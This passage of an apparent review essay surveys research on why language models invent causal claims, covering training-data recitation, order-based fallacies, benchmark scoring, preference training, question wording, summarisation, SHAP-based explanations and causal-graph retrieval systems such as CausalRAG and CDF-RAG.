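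Proving the conjecture would require finding the facts in the training data and showing that reciting them was the best strategy for reducing the training error. Zečević and colleagues consider both steps infeasible or extremely difficult, so they tested only how well models answer. One test had 20 questions about chains of causes. For example, the prompt stated that A causes B and B causes C, and the model had to decide whether A causes C. Some chains were longer. GPT-3 scored 45%, although answering yes every time would have scored 75%. GPT-4 answered all 20 correctly, but the questions may have been in its training data.

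A variant with invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong" is more informative, because no training text could have contained facts about them. GPT-3 answered none of the six questions correctly and GPT-4 answered all six. The test is very small, but it suggests that GPT-4 could combine causal statements it had just read rather than only recite its training text.

Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023) reported the result most often cited against the parrot view. According to Gao and colleagues, ChatGPT reached 97% accuracy on pairs of causally related variables. But the model only had to say which variable was the cause, not whether the two were causally related, so the figure, like a score on COPA's multiple-choice questions, does not measure how often the model invents causes. When Zečević and colleagues asked GPT-4 about every pair of variables in five small reference graphs, including the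 unconnected pairs, its F1 scores were only 0.51 to 0.64.

They also object that in such pairwise tests the model is given the names of the variables but not the measurements. A high score is therefore equally likely from a model that understands causation and from one that has memorized the right sentences. Low scores on unfamiliar problems don't prove recitation either, since a model may reason badly about some problems and well about others. Zečević and colleagues themselves regard the two sets of results as compatible.

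Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, looked for recitation by comparing open models' answers with their training text. The models were more accurate on causal relations that the text mentioned more often. Recitation would explain this correlation, but the relations that people write about most may also be the easiest to work out. The models also gave different answers about the same relation in different contexts, so their knowledge does not behave like a fixed list of facts.

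Recitation cannot be the only reason. The models that Carro and colleagues tested rated invented medicines as highly as real ones, even though they had nothing to recite about the invented ones. Gao and colleagues examined 100 wrong answers from each of three OpenAI models that had written out their reasoning about pairs of events from EventStoryLine. The most common error was inventing a circumstance that would connect the two events. This accounted for 31% of text-davinci-003's errors and 45% of GPT-4's, whereas false general knowledge accounted for 12% and 9%.

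In one example, a man walked into his former office with a shotgun, shot three people and fled. The model's reasoning was that people flee from intimidating situations and that walking into the office was the intimidating situation, so walking in caused him to flee. The generalisation is sound, but it applies better to the people in the office than to the gunman.

### The order of events

Causes come before their effects, and writers often mention them first. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) tested whether models infer causation from either kind of order. They invented 100 events with names like "event12", so that the model could not have read about them, and linked them in a hidden causal graph. They then wrote 40,000 short texts that stated which events happened before which, without mentioning causes, and trained Llama 2, an open-weight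 model from 2023, further on most of them. They then checked which of three statements the model assigned the highest probability: that X causes Y, that Y causes X, or that neither causes the other.

In the first experiment, all the training sentences mentioned the two events in the same order. The table shows how often the model concluded that X causes Y.

| Training sentences | Test wording "X causes Y" | Test wording "Y is caused by X" |
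|---|---|---|
| "X preceded Y" | 92.59% | 1.85% |
| "Y followed X" | 0% | 100% |

The two training sentences mean the same thing, and so do the two test wordings. The model chose whichever wording had the names in the order it had learned. The pattern remained when Joshi and colleagues replaced "causes" with phrases like "is related to", so the model had learned a word order rather than a causal relation. Larger versions of Llama 2 did no better.

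This intervention shows that the mechanism exists, but the mechanism probably matters less in ordinary models than the intervention suggests. Joshi and colleagues searched the Pile, a large public collection of training text, for 40 well-known causal relations, such as smoking and cancer. Where cause and effect appeared close together, the cause came first 60.77% of the time. In their experiment, reversing the order in even 10% of the training sentences made the model rely much less on position, and ordinary text is far more mixed than that. Some relations may still appear in one order often enough for the effect to matter.

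Once the training sentences mentioned the two events in both orders, the model began to use the order in which the events happened. It correctly concluded in 76.85% of cases that the later event had not caused the earlier one, where guessing would give 50%. But it also tended to infer that the earlier event had caused the later one, which is the post hoc fallacy. When X was the earlier event and the only options were "X causes Y" and "X does not cause Y", it chose the causal statement in 71.29% of cases. After training on sentences saying that Y would not have happened without X, which are much better evidence of causation, it did so in only 54.62%. Larger models committed the fallacy more often.

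All the pairs in this test were connected in the hidden graph, so the model's causal conclusions were true, though the training text did not support them. The experiment does not show how often a model would connect two unrelated events that happened in sequence. It tests what a model learns in training, which may differ from how it reads a story in its prompt.

Joshi and colleagues then added explicit causal statements to the training text, including negative ones such as "event6 does not cause event8". For pairs that these statements did not cover, the model now chose "no causal relation" more often than "X causes Y". This is the closest thing to a test of reporting bias, because stating some non-causes changed the model's answers about other pairs. However, the researchers added positive statements at the same time, so the negative ones may not explain the whole change.

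### Scoring that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a general account of why models make false statements and does not focus on causal claims. One part of the account covers pretraining, and the other covers the tests that developers use afterwards.

The part about pretraining is a proof that models will make some errors even if their training text has none. It treats a language model as a judge of statements, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If this judge often confuses valid statements with errors, the model must also write errors:

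error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements / number of possible errors) − δ

The misclassification rate is measured on an even mix of valid statements and randomly chosen errors. δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate will be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

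Like a birthday, the cause of a particular company's outage may appear in one report or in none, and the outage's symptoms fit many causes. The argument applies less well to general relations, such as the one between smoking and cancer, which many texts repeat.

Later training could train a model to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If there is a 30% chance that a configuration change caused an outage, naming the change earns 0.3 points on average and declining to answer earns none, so guessing scores better even when the evidence is weak. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks that the researchers examined gave no credit for abstaining.

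Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then gains from answering only if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which simplifies to p > t.

With a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point. Naming the configuration change now scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so the model does better by saying that it does not know.

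The arithmetic is sound, and the survey of benchmarks shows that the incentive is common. But the claim that this incentive has made models invent more causes is a conjecture. To test it, someone would have to train the same model under both scoring rules and compare the causal claims that the two versions make.

### Preference training

Developers also train models on human judgements of which answers are better, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a review, argues that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so models earn more reward for inventing a plausible answer than for admitting ignorance. This would favour definite causal explanations, but the review does not test whether it does.

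Gao and colleagues compared how FLAN-T5-Large, an open model from Google, judged event pairs with and without preference training on a public dataset from Anthropic.

| Collection | Non-causal pairs judged correctly, without preference training | With preference training |
|---|---|---|
| EventStoryLine | 18.6% | 1.5% |
| Causal-TimeBank | 23.0% | 0.9% |
| MAVEN-ERE | 12.8% | 0.8% |

The model had a strong bias towards yes from the start, and preference training left it saying yes to nearly everything. When Gao and colleagues searched the training data for an explanation, they found that only 10.29% of the questions with "why" also contained "not", and that "yes" was about twice as common as "no" in the preferred answers. They did not vary either feature, so neither is an established cause. The model may just have learned to say yes, even to questions that have nothing to do with causes,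 so the experiment does not show that a preference for confident explanations was responsible.

The effect can also go the other way, as some of OpenAI's models show. Gao and colleagues describe text-davinci-003 as text-davinci-002 with RLHF added. It was more accurate than its predecessor on non-causal pairs from EventStoryLine (67.7% against 43.1%) but less accurate on those from COPA, which asks everyday questions (82.3% against 92.4%). The next two models did much worse on COPA, with gpt-3.5-turbo at 43.2% and GPT-4 lower still. OpenAI has not published enough about their training for anyone to say why. Preference training can evidently strengthen the tendency to see causes, but whether it does depends on the model, the preference data and the test.

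### The wording of the question

A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted. *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (2021) explains that a presupposition is still assumed when it is part of a question, so the question in the paper's title assumes that some linguist invented the lightbulb. *CREPE* (2022), a benchmark of questions from real internet users, notes that a question with a false presupposition has no direct answer. The right response is to deny the presupposition.

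The question "Why did the advertising raise orders?" assumes that the advertising raised orders, a claim the shop's figures do not support. "Why did orders rise?" assumes only that orders rose, but people who ask it usually expect the answer to name a cause. A model that names the most likely candidate gives the kind of answer they expect, but it may have no evidence for that cause.

Experiments on presuppositions make this explanation plausible but do not confirm it. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) varied the phrases that introduce a presupposition, the sentences around them and the probability of the scenario. As its title indicates, models often failed to reject false presuppositions. But it tested political misinformation, and a model might handle a sales table differently. A closer test would give a model the same table with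 each of these questions, "Why did orders rise?", "Do these figures show why orders rose?" and "What happened to orders?", and compare the number of unsupported causes in the answers.

There is better evidence that wording in general matters. Gao and colleagues asked text-davinci-003 about the same EventStoryLine pairs using several wordings. When asked whether there was a causal relationship, the model judged 67.7% of the non-causal pairs correctly. This fell to 46.5% when the question used "lead to", and to 0.8% when it was based on what would have happened otherwise. Asking about a "one-step" causal relationship raised accuracy on the non-causal pairs to 91.7% but lowered it on the causal pairs from 74.4% to 44.4%. The stricter wording made the model less likely to say yes to any pair, causal or not. Okumura compared academic and practical prompts and found a similarly large effect in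 models from 2026.

### How far training can shift the tendency

Zhao and Yan's training method greatly reduced this tendency in one small model, cutting Qwen2.5-1.5B's causal hallucination rate from about 84 points to 6. First, a large model writes out its reasoning about one causal and one non-causal pair of events. A medium-sized model then follows these two examples to write reasoning for thousands of EventStoryLine pairs, and the researchers keep only the reasoning that leads to the right answer. The small model rewrites this reasoning in its own words and then trains on the result.

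One pair comes from a sentence about a lawyer who argued that an actress should stay at a clinic until a judge approved her placement. Before training, the small model's answer was that the arguing had caused the approval. After training, its answer was that the approval was a separate, future event, not described in the text as a result of the argument.

Training on the correct yes-or-no labels without reasoning lowered the rate only to 66.67 points. Most of the training pairs were non-causal, so showing the model more non-causes was not enough. In preliminary tests, longer reasoning worked better. Traces averaging 242 tokens (words or parts of words) brought the rate to about 60 points, and traces averaging 482 tokens brought it to about 31. The rewriting step also mattered, because without it the rate in the main experiment stayed above 20 points.

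The model also improved on material it had not trained on. On Causal-TimeBank, the rate fell from 84.55 to 11.37 points. On event pairs from different sentences of a longer passage, it fell from 54.52 to 1.41, but the published figures imply that the model still called about 31% of the non-causal pairs causal. For a second small model, Llama3.2-1B, the rate on EventStoryLine fell from 76.43 to 9.14 points, but the model still called about 41% of the non-causal pairs causal.

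Zhao and Yan also added false hints to the questions, such as a claim that a non-causal pair was causal. These hints are similar to false presuppositions, except that the prompt states the claim openly. The trained Qwen model's accuracy on non-causal pairs fell only from about 63% to 62%. The researchers did not report how the model handled the same hints before training, so this resistance may not come from the training.

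The experiment shows that a few thousand worked examples can largely remove a small model's preference for answering "yes". It does not show where the preference came from, because the same examples could offset a bias from pretraining text, from preference training or from both. Both models had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer and only had to judge pairs of events named in the question. It is still unknown whether such training would stop a large model from inventing a cause when it comments on a sales table.

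## Does giving the model the source text or data prevent invented causes?

A model that has never seen a shop's records can only guess why the shop's orders rose. Putting the records, or the relevant study or report, into the prompt and telling the model to work from them helps with facts, because models mostly reproduce the figures and findings they are given correctly. It does not reliably prevent invented causes, because many documents and tables show only that things occurred together, and models often report that one caused the other.

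### Headlines about correlations

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2024), in *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, asked three models to write a news headline for each of 100 research abstracts. The abstracts came from Spurious Correlations, a website that collects pairs of statistics that move together without any plausible connection, such as UFO sightings in Utah and US patents. Any headline that named a cause was therefore unsupported. The researchers sorted the headlines by hand into four types.

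| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Correlational | "Math Degrees and Dollar Store Searches: A Surprising Link Revealed!" |
| Conditionally causal | "Taylor Swift's Popularity May Be Driving Up Fossil Fuel Use..." |
| Directly causal | "Balloon Boy Meme Blows Up Fiji's Wind Power" |
| No claim | "Meme Magic or Managerial Madness?..." |

Causal claims appeared in 35% of the headlines from GPT-4o-mini and 34% of those from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate. Earlier research found the same exaggeration in 22% of press releases written by people.

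In another version of the task, the user wrongly told the model that the study had uncovered a "causal relationship". All three models then wrote causal headlines more often, although the abstract was still in the prompt. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose the most, by 17%. Given an abstract on Will Smith's films and electricity generation in Kosovo, one model called the films "The Surprising Force Behind Kosovo's Electricity Surge". Even with the false suggestion, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote causal headlines less often than the other two models did without it.

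Even the neutral prompt was slightly misleading, because it described each study as a "scientific experiment", the kind of study that can establish a cause. The prompt may therefore have led to some of the causal headlines.

The contingency study by Carro and colleagues included a larger version of the neutral task, with 1,000 abstracts. GPT-4o-mini wrote causal headlines for 35.4% of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro for 28.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 17.5%. When the models wrote as senior researchers announcing their own findings on a university website, the rates were 30.1% for GPT-4o-mini, 30.9% for Gemini and 12.9% for Claude.

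Some of these abstracts explicitly warned that correlation does not imply causation, but the warning made almost no difference. In the journalist's role, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote correlational headlines for 85.7% of the abstracts with the warning and 84.1% of those with neither a warning nor causal wording. The figure was 71.7% for abstracts with causal wording. GPT-4o-mini wrote slightly more causal headlines for abstracts with the warning than for those with causal wording. However, the researchers compared different abstracts, not the same abstracts with and without the warning, so other differences between them may have hidden an effect.

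These rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary summaries. Headlines have to attract readers, and the abstracts have a joking tone (one describes a "shockingly electrifying relationship"), so a model may simply have matched that style.

### Summaries that go further than the source

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original abstracts and articles from leading journals. It counted a summary as broader than its source if the summary dropped a limit on who the finding applied to, changed a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. It did not measure causal claims.

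Overgeneralizing a finding and inventing a cause overlap only partly. One abstract reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes among women with a history of gestational diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee counted this as a change of tense, but it also turns an association into an effect. DeepSeek's summary of another abstract said that weight-loss surgery "is associated" with less cancer, where the original had "was associated". Peters and Chin-Yee also counted this summary as broader than the original, though it adds no causal claim. Because the study counted both kinds of change, its percentages don't measure how often the models invented causes.

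Instructing the model not to introduce any inaccuracies made the summaries worse. Compared with a plain request, it raised the odds of a broad conclusion by a factor of 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The table shows the share of summaries of 100 medical abstracts that contained a broad conclusion. Only 20% of the abstracts themselves contained one.

| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
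|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but did not test, that mentioning inaccuracy may cause it, as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, did help. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7.

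Supplying the full paper did not prevent broad conclusions either. When models summarised 100 complete medical articles, the odds that a summary drew a broad conclusion were 6.7 times the odds for the original articles and 4.9 times the odds for medical experts' summaries of the same articles. The models left out the restrictions even though the prompt included the methods and stated limitations.

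A faithful summary can also pass on an exaggeration from its source. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used an open-weight OpenAI model to rate how strongly different parts of each paper stated the main result. Outside the social sciences and humanities, abstracts and conclusions tended to make stronger claims than the discussion did. When an article is behind a paywall, a model can often read only the abstract, so it starts from the stronger version. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) found that models overestimate a treatment's benefit when the abstract contains spin, wording that makes results look better than they are. When 22 models wrote simplified versions for lay readers, they tended to keep the spin.

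### Requiring quotations

A stricter form of grounding requires the model to back each claim with an exact quotation. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 14 models, using 222 questions about American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. A program checked whether each quotation appeared in the guideline, and a language model judged whether it supported every detail of the claim.

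Claude Opus 5 provided an exact quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%. Nearly all the other quotations supported part of the claim. When Zhang and colleagues looked for better quotations in the sections Claude Opus 5 had read, the share of its claims that were fully supported rose to 85.1%. The model had mostly quoted too little rather than invented things, though about one claim in seven still lacked full support.

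These figures cover clinical claims of every kind. With causal claims, there is the added problem that a quotation can be exact and relevant and still not justify the claim. A paper may report that "patients who took the drug had fewer strokes", and a hurried reader will accept this as support for "the drug prevents strokes". Whether the quotation supports that claim depends on how the patients came to take the drug.

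Models themselves are unreliable at this judgement. *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to classify causal hypotheses in medicine and support their answers with evidence from scientific papers. Their accuracy ranged from 53% to 82%. Most accepted every true hypothesis but also many false ones, the same bias GPT-4 showed with pairs of events. GPT-4o was the exception, missing 46% of the true hypotheses.

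### Explaining a prediction

Companies and hospitals also use language models to put the output of a smaller prediction program into words. They usually give the model a table of SHAP values as evidence. SHAP values take the difference between the program's prediction for one case and its average prediction, and assign each input a share of that difference based on how much the input changes the prediction in combination with the others. They do not show what causes the outcome, because a program can predict well from an input that merely occurs alongside it.

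Take the shop's forecasting program again, with the advertisement as its only input. Its forecast for an advertised week is 62% and its average forecast is 50%, so the advertisement accounts for the other 12 points:

| Input | Value | Contribution to the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | yes | +12 percentage points |

Suppose a model writes, "The advertisement raised the forecast by 12 points because it brought new customers into the shop." Everything before "because" matches the row. The model invented the part about new customers, which is false since advertising has no effect on orders in this example.

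Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, developed a method for separating these two parts. Four language models wrote short narratives about predictions of football awards, credit risk and students' exam results. GPT-4o then extracted four things for each input in a narrative: its rank in importance, its sign (whether it raised or lowered the prediction), its value, and any assumption about why it mattered. A program can compare the rank, sign and value with the table, but not an assumption such as "aggressive play is not appreciated in football", because nothing in the table corresponds to it.

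The models got most of the checkable content right. With detailed instructions, they gave the correct sign in 96% to nearly 100% of cases, the correct value in 96% to 100%, and the correct rank in 82% to 98%. With brief instructions, they gave the correct sign in only 77% to 92% of cases, so better prompting reduces errors of fact. The models made the assumptions because the prompt asked them to suggest why each input might have mattered, a request that a user who wants a readable explanation might also make.

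The researchers scored the assumptions by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a sentence is according to a language model. When they rewrote 47 assumptions to make them less reasonable, perplexity rose in 42 cases. But low perplexity only shows that a claim sounds familiar. "Advertising brings in customers" would have low perplexity even if it were false for the shop being described.

Models can also follow what is familiar instead of the table they are given. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the order and all the signs in the SHAP tables before the models wrote their narratives. The models still gave the original sign in 15% to 31% of cases, although a model that followed the altered table would almost never have done so. In the student data, they most often restored the sign for past course failures, which the altered table showed as improving a student's chances. The models had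 apparently replaced an absurd statement with a sensible one. That would be a serious fault in practice, because a user who asks for an explanation may want to find out whether the program has learned something absurd.

### Adding medical knowledge

If a model adds reasons anyway, one response is to give it good ones. *NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts whether patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital and explains the prediction in prose. The language model received the SHAP results, the patient's measurements, a hierarchy of medical terms, a collection of clinical facts and the patient's notes. The hierarchy records which conditions are kinds of other conditions, so it is not a causal graph.

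A different language model scored 30 narratives for the same patient data, along with a plain text version of the SHAP values, from 0 to 1.

| | SHAP text | Grounded narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Help in making sense of the case | 0.270 | 0.793 |
| Average | 0.558 | 0.807 |

The narratives scored much higher on average but barely higher on faithfulness, which measures whether an explanation reflects the program's inputs without inventing causes. Invented content also lowers the score for making sense of the case, but picking out and organising the important inputs raises it, so the rise in that score does not show that the narratives invented less. The extra knowledge made the explanations more convincing but not measurably more faithful. No clinicians have rated them yet.

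Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that the model added outside information even though it had the five sources and explicit rules against doing so. A smaller model made basic factual errors, sometimes stating that a patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine when the input recorded that neither drug was in use.

The prompt also prohibited any mention of SHAP or how the program works. This makes the text easier to read, but it turns statements about a prediction into statements about a patient. For example, one narrative said that the patient's risk factors "collectively elevate their mortality risk". In the hospital data, 40.9% of the patients who died had received norepinephrine, compared with 19.5% of the survivors. Doctors give this drug to patients with dangerously low blood pressure, so the program is right to treat it as a sign of danger. But a narrative that listed the drug among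 the things raising the patient's risk would present it as a cause of the danger rather than a sign of it.

### Better decisions or only more trust?

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such narratives help readers judge weekly forecasts of a French household's electricity use. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, took the place of human readers and were instructed to act as someone with little background in statistics.

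In one experiment, the readers guessed which of four ranges the forecast's error fell into. They were right in 41.7% of cases when they had the inputs, the SHAP values and the program's past accuracy, and in 39.2% when they also had a narrative. Another experiment added a placebo, a narrative about a different week.

| | Correct | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No narrative | 45.0% | 3.81 |
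| Narrative for the right week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Narrative for another week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance. The matching narrative raised confidence by a small but statistically significant amount. The placebo's effect on confidence narrowly missed significance, but it did not differ reliably from the matching narrative's effect, so any explanation may have been enough to raise confidence.

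The accuracy results are weaker evidence than they look. The error was between 5% and 15% in 29 of the 60 weeks, so a reader who always chose that range would have been right 48% of the time. The readers never did better than that, and a narrative is unlikely to improve the decisions of readers who cannot do the task.

The clearest result came from forecasts based on corrupted inputs, such as abnormally low electricity use in winter. The readers identified 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without a narrative, but only 15% with one. They also accepted slightly more of the sound forecasts when given a narrative (98.3%, up from 95.0%), so the narratives seem to have made them more trusting in general. The model that wrote the narratives had described the corrupted inputs as if nothing were wrong. Lukassen and colleagues expect the problem to be at least as large for human readers, but nobody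 has tested these narratives on people.

### From facts to causes

More evidence would not have solved every problem described here, because models sometimes fail to use the evidence they already have. The models Okumura tested rarely questioned a causal reading when they gave practical advice, but they usually did when asked to reconsider the same figures. The request did not mention confounders or any other specific problem, so the models found these on their own.

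In other cases the evidence itself is insufficient. A model that receives only the shop's totals can copy 62% and 38% perfectly and still wrongly credit the advertising. If the table also separates holiday weeks from ordinary ones, the model can find that the gap disappears within each group. But the table might also record whether the shelves were empty at the end of each week. Empty shelves are closely related to orders, as the season is, but they are a result of orders. Comparing advertised with other weeks only among those that ended with empty shelves would be a mistake, because nearly all of these weeks had high orders, and even a successful campaign would seem to have had no effect. Deciding to hold the season fixed and leave the shelves out of the comparison requires the direction of the causal arrows, which the figures alone do not provide.

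## Does retrieving from a causal graph give better-supported explanations?

A causal graph shows which variables affect which, information the shop's table lacks. Several research teams have built systems that retrieve parts of such a graph and give them to the model along with the question. These systems usually beat ordinary retrieval on question-answering tests, but the tests rarely measure how often the model invents causes. When researchers tested the components separately, much of the improvement came from steps largely unrelated to causation, such as rewriting the question or discarding irrelevant material.

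### How CausalRAG works

Ordinary retrieval cuts documents into passages and picks the ones closest in meaning to the question. It can miss a passage that explains an outcome in different words. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *CausalRAG*, try to find such passages by following causal links. Their system works in five steps:

1. A language model turns the documents into a graph. Entities and concepts become nodes, and any relation the model finds between two of them becomes an edge.
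2. A program selects the k nodes closest in meaning to the question.
3. It follows the edges from these nodes for up to s steps and collects what it reaches.
4. A language model looks for causal paths in this material and writes a report on them, the causal summary.
5. The model answers the question from the causal summary.

In one example, a user uploads a marketing paper and asks how combinations of influence tactics affect the chance of winning a sales contract. Ordinary retrieval finds passages about the tactics but not the mechanism linking them to the contract. CausalRAG finds a path from the tactics to the buyer's attention and then to the contract, and its answer includes the role of the buyer's attention.

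The edges of the graph from the first step can stand for any relation, so it is not a causal graph. The method does not identify causes until the fourth step, when a model decides which relations are causal. In the experiments this model was GPT-4o-mini, which wrote causal headlines for about 35% of the spurious correlations in Carro and colleagues' study. The model's instructions in this step are to explain the "observed causal relationships", even though there may be none. The instructions for the final answer are more careful, requiring the model to preserve words such as "may" and to admit when the summary does not contain the answer.

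### What the scores measure

Wang, Han and colleagues used Ragas, an automatic scoring program, to grade the systems from 0 to 100. Faithfulness measures how well the answer agrees with the documents. Context precision measures how much of the retrieved material is relevant, and context recall measures how much of the relevant material the system retrieved.

CausalRAG scored 78.00 for faithfulness, 92.86 for precision and 49.46 for recall. The researchers report that it beat ordinary retrieval and three graph-based alternatives on all three measures. GraphRAG, a widely used system without a causal step, scored 89.18 for precision and 41.54 for recall when it searched the graph directly. When it searched summaries of whole regions of the graph, it scored 66.67 for precision and about 55 for faithfulness. HippoRAG2, another graph-based system, scored 73.72 for precision and 67.36 for faithfulness.

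The test used a small collection of documents, totaling 21,285 tokens, or roughly 16,000 words. The published shares of documents from each field exactly match a total of 98 documents, which would make the average document 217 tokens long, about the length of an abstract. The full text of the marketing paper in the example above has 16,000 tokens, so the whole collection is only about a third longer than that one paper. A current model could read all of it in a single prompt, without retrieval.

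A language model also wrote the questions, five for each document, and many are not about causes. For example, one question about a 1989 abstract on calculating the energy of atoms is how accurate a particular method is for boron. A system can answer that correctly without making a causal claim.

The systems also received different amounts of material. Each started from three items, but CausalRAG then followed the edges for up to three more steps. The amount matters a great deal, since CausalRAG's average score rose from 0.534 to 0.824 when the number of starting items (k) and the number of steps (s) were both raised from 1 to 5. The study did not test a version with an ordinary summary in place of the causal one. CausalRAG's gain over the other systems may therefore come from retrieving more text and summarising it, whether or not the summary is about causes.

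Readers could learn little about causation even from a perfect set of scores, because an answer that repeats a false causal claim from a document still counts as faithful. Faithfulness would fall if the model invented a cause that no document mentions, but it would fall just as much if the model got a date wrong, so readers cannot tell from a score of 78 how many of the errors were causal.

The paper also uses "causal" where "relevant" would do. It defines context precision as the share of retrieved material that is causally related to the question, and gives the example of a user who asks how an article defines AI. The article's own definition is relevant to that question but doesn't cause anything. The paper also gives diapers and beer as an example of a possible causal connection, but they are better known as a textbook example of an association, since people buy them together.

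Graph retrieval without a causal step has had mixed results in comparisons with ordinary retrieval. In the CausalRAG experiments, graphs tended to raise precision and lower recall. In *LinearRAG* (2025), by contrast, graph-based systems retrieved somewhat more of the evidence, but their material was less relevant (36.86% to 54.61%, compared with 62.87% for ordinary retrieval). *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) cites an earlier study in which graph retrieval was 13.4% less accurate on Natural Questions, a standard test of factual questions. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (2025) concludes that designers should not treat the two methods as mutually exclusive.

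### CausalRAG2

In a large graph, a search that starts in one cluster of topics may never reach the cluster that holds the answer. *CausalRAG2* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) divides the graph into modules, which are groups of closely connected nodes, and uses a language model to summarise each one. The model then compares pairs of summaries and adds a link, called a causal gate, wherever a causal connection seems plausible. The search starts from the nodes and modules closest to the question and prioritises gates over ordinary edges. Finally, a model keeps the items that appear to form a causal path to the answer and discards the rest.

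Wang, Liang and colleagues also use "causal" loosely, to cover logical dependencies and sequences of events described in the text, although models tend to mistake a sequence of events for causation. The gates have no direction, so a gate between a module on advertising and one on orders would look the same whether advertising affected orders or orders affected advertising.

The researchers tested the system on five existing question sets and a new one, HolisQA. A language model wrote the HolisQA questions from scientific papers published in 2025, and each answer has to combine at least three sentences. The table averages the results over HolisQA's five fields. LeanRAG also arranges its graph in layers but has no causal step.

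| | Word overlap with the reference answer | Context recall | Relevance of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 33.8 | 50.4 | 59.6 |
| CausalRAG | 36.7 | 52.9 | 60.6 |
| LeanRAG | 37.9 | 58.6 | 57.4 |
| CausalRAG2 | 39.8 | 64.2 | 62.3 |

The original CausalRAG beat ordinary retrieval by only one to three points, and on business papers it did worse on all three measures. CausalRAG2 did best, but LeanRAG, which does not look for causes, achieved about two thirds of CausalRAG2's gain in word overlap. CausalRAG2 also used about five times as many tokens per question as ordinary retrieval. The main results do not include faithfulness, so they provide even less evidence about invented causes than the earlier study did.

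When Wang, Liang and colleagues added the components one at a time, modules or gates alone raised recall but lowered the other two scores, because they brought in irrelevant material along with the evidence. All three scores rose only once the final filter was added, so the better answers depended on it. The filter's prompt instructs the model to act as a "causality analyst", but then to pick the most important items and label the least important ones as spurious, which is close to ordinary relevance filtering. The researchers compared two versions of the prompt, but both ask for causal items, so they did not test whether asking for relevant items would work equally well.

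The best evidence that the causal links themselves matter comes from a test on 500 computer science questions. The test changed how the system chose gates but kept the number of gates the same.

| Gates connect | Word overlap | Context recall | Relevance of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs of modules | 23.86 | 59.26 | 46.65 |
| The most similar pairs | 24.87 | 59.37 | 47.14 |
| Pairs that a model judged causal | 31.62 | 60.98 | 58.31 |

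Adding 25% more gates at random lowered the word overlap to 27.87, and removing a quarter of the causal gates lowered it to 28.60, so the choice of gates clearly affects the answers. But ordinary retrieval, which uses no gates, scored 28.87 on the full set of computer science questions. Much of the gap in the table therefore comes from bad gates making the answers worse, rather than from good gates improving them.

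Two experts reviewed 200 gates and accepted 191 as valid causal relationships. Their review supports the model's judgement that the topics are causally connected, but because the gates have no direction, it cannot show whether an answer correctly states which topic is the cause.

### CDF-RAG

*CDF-RAG* (Khatibi, Wang and Rahmani, 2025) uses a graph with directed edges. A small language model trained to recognise causal sentences extracts cause-and-effect pairs from text. GPT-4 then accepts, rejects or reverses each pair, and the accepted pairs become edges in the graph. The prompt instructs GPT-4 to rely on its own knowledge, so each edge depends on GPT-4's judgement as well as on the text.

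When a question arrives, a trained program decides whether to expand it, simplify it or split it into parts. The system then retrieves both ordinary passages and paths from the graph, and a model writes an answer. Two checks follow:

causal score = retrieved arrows that the answer reflects / all retrieved arrows

hallucination score = 1 − (claims in the answer that match the retrieved material / all claims in the answer)

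If the causal score is too low or the hallucination score too high, the model has to try again.

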